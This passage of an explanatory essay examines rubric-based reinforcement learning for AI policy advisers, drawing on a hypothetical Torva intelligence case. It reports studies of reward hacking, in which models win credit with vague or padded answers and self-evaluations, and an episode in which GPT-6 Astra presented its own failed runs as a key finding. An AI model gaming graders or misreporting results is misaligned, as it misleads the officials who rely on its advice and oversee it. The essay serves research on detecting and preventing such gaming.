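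3. An autograder marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer.
4. Software combines the marks into a reward between 0 and 1. In a common version, it adds the weights of the good features that are present and the faults that are absent, then divides by the total weight.
5. The software compares each answer with the average of its group and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
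6. The process repeats with new questions, thousands of times.

A rubric for a question about the Torvan bridges might have four criteria. Describing the sources has a weight of 2, giving a likelihood from ICD 203's table has a weight of 3, and weighing an alternative to an attack, such as an exercise, also has a weight of 3. The fourth criterion is a fault, presenting a judgment as a fact, and a draft earns its weight of 2 by avoiding it. One draft meets every criterion except weighing an alternative, so it gets (2 + 3 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A second describes its sources but fails the other three criteria, so it gets 0.2. A third adds one sentence to the first draft, "Torva may have other plans." An autograder that applies the rubric loosely would count that sentence as weighing an alternative and give the draft 1.0.

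The average is 0.63, so training pushes the model hardest towards the third draft. Under ICD 203 that sentence should get no credit. If the autograder keeps making this mistake, the model will learn to write such sentences whenever a question calls for alternatives. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Developers turned to rubrics because the older kind of reward needs an answer that software can check, such as a number or a program that passes its tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats that kind of reward as a rubric with one criterion, whether the answer is right. An adviser's rubric could also include accuracy for questions whose answers are known. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that used checkable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open ones, and the combination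 did better than either alone. Results from the tournament's hybrid group, which researchers judged on both accuracy and reasoning, suggest that combining the two can help people too.

### How models satisfy a rubric without improving

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what goes wrong. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak autograder (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

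With the weak autograder, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just started receiving credit. All three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these credits early in the medical training and 65 per cent by the end. On scientific questions the figure rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong autograder it didn't climb, staying between 15 and 28 per cent. Two larger versions of Qwen2.5, trained on the medical questions with the weak autograder, showed much the same rise as the small one.

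The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. They are easy to imagine in a report on Torva:

- The answer meets part of a criterion. The rubric asks for an alternative and its likelihood, and the report only names the alternative. These made up 36 per cent.
- The grader fills in something the answer leaves out. The report never says that it assumes Torva would stock ammunition before attacking, but the grader works this out and gives credit anyway (35 per cent).
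- The answer is merely on the right topic. The rubric asks how reliable the clerk is, and the report describes the clerk's job (29 per cent).

The weak autograder made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers. An adviser could do this by ending every report with a paragraph on how well the report meets ICD 203.

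Better grading did not solve the whole problem. The researchers asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong autograder. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. On scales from 1 to 7, the ratings changed as follows:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
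|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones, probably because the easiest way to score well on the rubrics was to include more. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent was for avoiding errors and other faults.

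The study can't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. The four main runs also used the same small model from 2024, the researchers ran each setup only once, and the judges were AI models. But the rubric-free judgments got worse in all four runs, so the decline was probably not an accident of a single run.

ICD 203 may have the same weakness. Most of its tradecraft standards require analysts to include something: descriptions of sources, an explanation of uncertainty, alternatives, implications, a note on what has changed, and visuals. Graders can use the third and sixth standards to penalise faults, such as an assumption presented as fact or a conclusion that doesn't follow. They normally don't grade the eighth, on accuracy. Human analysts have deadlines and editors who cut padding, but a model in training has neither,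 so its rubric needs explicit penalties for unsupported claims and unnecessary material.

A weighted sum can also make a failed report look nearly good enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how models performed on tasks done by staff at the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but each task would still have been rejected or sent back to a human author for revision. Hong, Burnham and Bye suspect that the models were collecting the easier points. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard for employees. A reward could allow for this by capping the score of any report with a fatal flaw at a low level. But in the London experiment, minimum levels for each criterion made human graders less consistent,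 and a noisier reward would teach the model less.

### What worked in mathematics

Rewarding a model's reasoning, which researchers call process supervision, has a good record in mathematics. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school word problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers as rewarding each step, but more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in models' solutions to competition problems. The researchers trained one grader on these marks and another on final answers only, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the other.

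These results are now dated, but they contributed to the hope that process grades could do the same for advice. A step in a proof is unusually easy to grade, though, because a competent stranger can tell from the page alone whether it follows from the earlier steps. If every step is valid and the premises are true, the conclusion is also true.

A policy argument can fail even when every step is reasonable. If a forecast depends on ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A grader who approves each claim may not notice this. The argument can also fail because it omits something. If the author leaves out a report that ammunition has reached Kelm, every remaining sentence may be correct, and the grader has no bad step to mark.

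Lightman and colleagues could also check their graders, because they knew the right answers to the mathematics problems and could see whether the solutions a grader scored highest were correct. An agency that grades reports only on their reasoning has no such check, and it could reward the wrong habits for years. But checking answers isn't enough, even in mathematics. The survey describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in solutions that an answer check would accept. Rubrics and answer checks catch different faults, which is a reason to want both for policy analysis.

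### The case for training on rubrics

The main attraction of rubrics is that they can grade advice on the many important questions that have no outcome to learn from. A developer can't train an adviser on whether a deterrent worked, since nobody sees what would have happened without it. Even a forecast that does resolve may take months, while a rubric score is ready in seconds, before anyone has acted on the advice.

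Automated grading is also cheap. Dev and colleagues estimate that their autograder took less than a thousandth as much time and money as nonexpert human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures imply that even their most expensive main grader made about 5,000 judgments for roughly $20. Few agencies could afford to have people grade every answer in a training run, because a single model may write hundreds of thousands of them.

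Officials can also read a rubric and object to it. If an adviser keeps recommending caution, they can look for a criterion that rewards caution and change its weight. They have no such list for a model trained only on whether readers liked its answers. A fair-looking criterion can still have effects that nobody foresaw, as happened with the medical rubrics. But the researchers could find that imbalance by sorting the criteria into types, and it is reasonable to ask any agency to do the same before it starts training.

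Rubrics can teach some useful habits whether or not they improve accuracy. An adviser that reliably names its sources and gives deadlines for its forecasts is easier to check.

### Gaming, persuasion and advisers that outgrow their graders

Developers have several replies to the problem of gaming. One is to use a better autograder, which clearly helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Others change the rubric:

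- *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of the criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and makes support for claims an explicit part of the score.

All three seem sensible, and an agency could combine them, but none would supply a criterion that nobody has thought of. Revising the rubric during training also makes it harder for officials to know what the adviser learned from, unless the developer keeps every version.

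Persuasive error is harder to deal with. Readers can see that a badly argued report needs caution, and training on tradecraft scores removes that warning whether or not the judgment has improved. In the tournament, readers acted more often on comments from people judged on their reasoning, even though those people's own forecasts were worse. In a similar case from Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. This would have earned full credit under a rubric that required only a clear main finding supported by figures.

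A defender of rubrics can argue that a reader is better off with reasons to check than with a bare conclusion, which is true if someone checks them. An official with ten minutes and a well-written report probably won't, so the agency needs graders to check the reasons beforehand, using the source documents as well as the report.

The last objection concerns advisers that are more capable than their graders. Such an adviser might make an error that no grader could find, or use a sound argument that the graders mark down because they can't follow it. Training would then encourage such errors and discourage such arguments.

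Checking is often easier than writing, so an autograder doesn't need to be a good strategist to detect that an endnote leads to the wrong document. Checking for a missing alternative has much less of this advantage, because the grader has to think of the alternative first. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the model learned to exploit its autograders even though they were stronger than it was. An adviser could therefore do the same before it outgrows its graders, and the problem would presumably get worse afterward.

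Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no stronger grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable those answers are for the same model without it. The gap between the two probabilities closes as the model absorbs the rubric, and when it stops closing, it is probably time to stop training. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak autograder's own reward never indicated when to stop. But the panel's score came from the same rubrics, so this method can show that the autograder is failing without showing that the rubric is incomplete.

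People can check an AI adviser's forecasts against outcomes without being cleverer than the adviser. If it assigns a 10 per cent probability to each of a hundred events and thirty happen, a simple count is enough to show that something is wrong.

### Testing a rubric before relying on it

An agency could test an autograder and its rubric in three steps, starting before any training. Researchers have tried parts of this, but applying it to tradecraft scores is an inference.

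First, experts take 60 sound reports and make a copy of each with one planted fault, such as a deleted alternative, an endnote to the wrong document or an assumption rewritten as a fact. The autograder scores all 120 reports unlabeled, and the agency counts how many of the planted faults it finds. The agency must also count the faults the autograder reports in the clean versions, because a grader that marked everything as faulty would find every planted fault.

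If the autograder finds 48 of the 60, its detection rate is 80 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points. Results for each type of fault are much less certain. With ten examples of one type, finding all ten is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, because an autograder with that miss rate would find all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). An agency that cares most about catching analyses that omit alternatives should therefore plant more faults of that type.

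Some of the altered copies should be no worse in substance than the originals. The agency could pad one set to twice the length and have the autograder rewrite another. If either set scores higher than the originals, the autograder is biased. The agency should also delete contrary evidence from reports and test whether the autograder detects the omission, first with only the report and then with the source documents too. The first result shows how much the agency misses if it grades reports without the source documents.

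Research supports this step only indirectly. Mahmoud and colleagues' three types of mistake are a good guide to which faults to plant, and *RubricArmor* mentions benchmarks that test rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks. An autograder that finds planted faults in intelligence reports may also find natural ones, but this is an inference. Natural faults may be subtler, because the author missed them too.

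The second step is to compare rubric scores with accuracy. The adviser writes reports on questions that will resolve after its training data ends, the autograder scores them immediately, and the agency calculates Brier scores when the answers are known. This is much easier with an AI adviser than with people, because the AI can write several reports on each question. The agency can then check whether the better-graded reports on the same question were more accurate, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions. But twenty reports on one coup still provide only one outcome, so the agency needs a hundred or more separate questions, as it would with human analysts.

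The agency should repeat the comparison after training. If the average rubric score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the average Brier score on comparable questions stays at 0.18, the training has improved the reports' presentation but not their measured accuracy. The correlation between rubric scores and accuracy may also weaken, because a habit that once distinguished careful reports now appears in all of them.

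In the tournament, human forecasters whose explanations earned higher ratings were modestly more accurate. Autograder scores may likewise predict the accuracy of an AI adviser's reports, and may continue to do so after the adviser has trained on those scores, but this is an inference until an agency compares the scores with the reports' accuracy.

The third step is to reserve some criteria for testing. The agency could train an adviser on the criteria for sources, likelihood and alternatives, and hold back those for assumptions and unsupported claims. An adviser that has become more careful should improve on the held-back criteria too, while one that has only learned the wording of the training rubric will not improve and may get worse.

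Mahmoud and colleagues tested a version of this in medicine. They checked their model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, which they had not used in training. With the weak autograder, the model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong autograder, the score kept improving until the end of training. *Rubric Dropout* does something similar for a different purpose, since criteria left out of one training step can return in the next. Every 20 steps, it also uses a stronger grader from another model family and tracks how far the training grader's scores rise above that grader's.

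The claim that held-back tradecraft criteria would work as well as the medical ones did is an inference. The nine standards overlap, so an adviser that learns to list alternatives will also look better on logic. A held-back criterion that close to a training one would be a weak test. It would be safer for people who did not write the training rubric to write the held-back criteria. Developers should also check the held-back scores rarely, because if they try twenty versions of an adviser and keep the one with the best held-back score, they have begun to train on those criteria and will need new ones.
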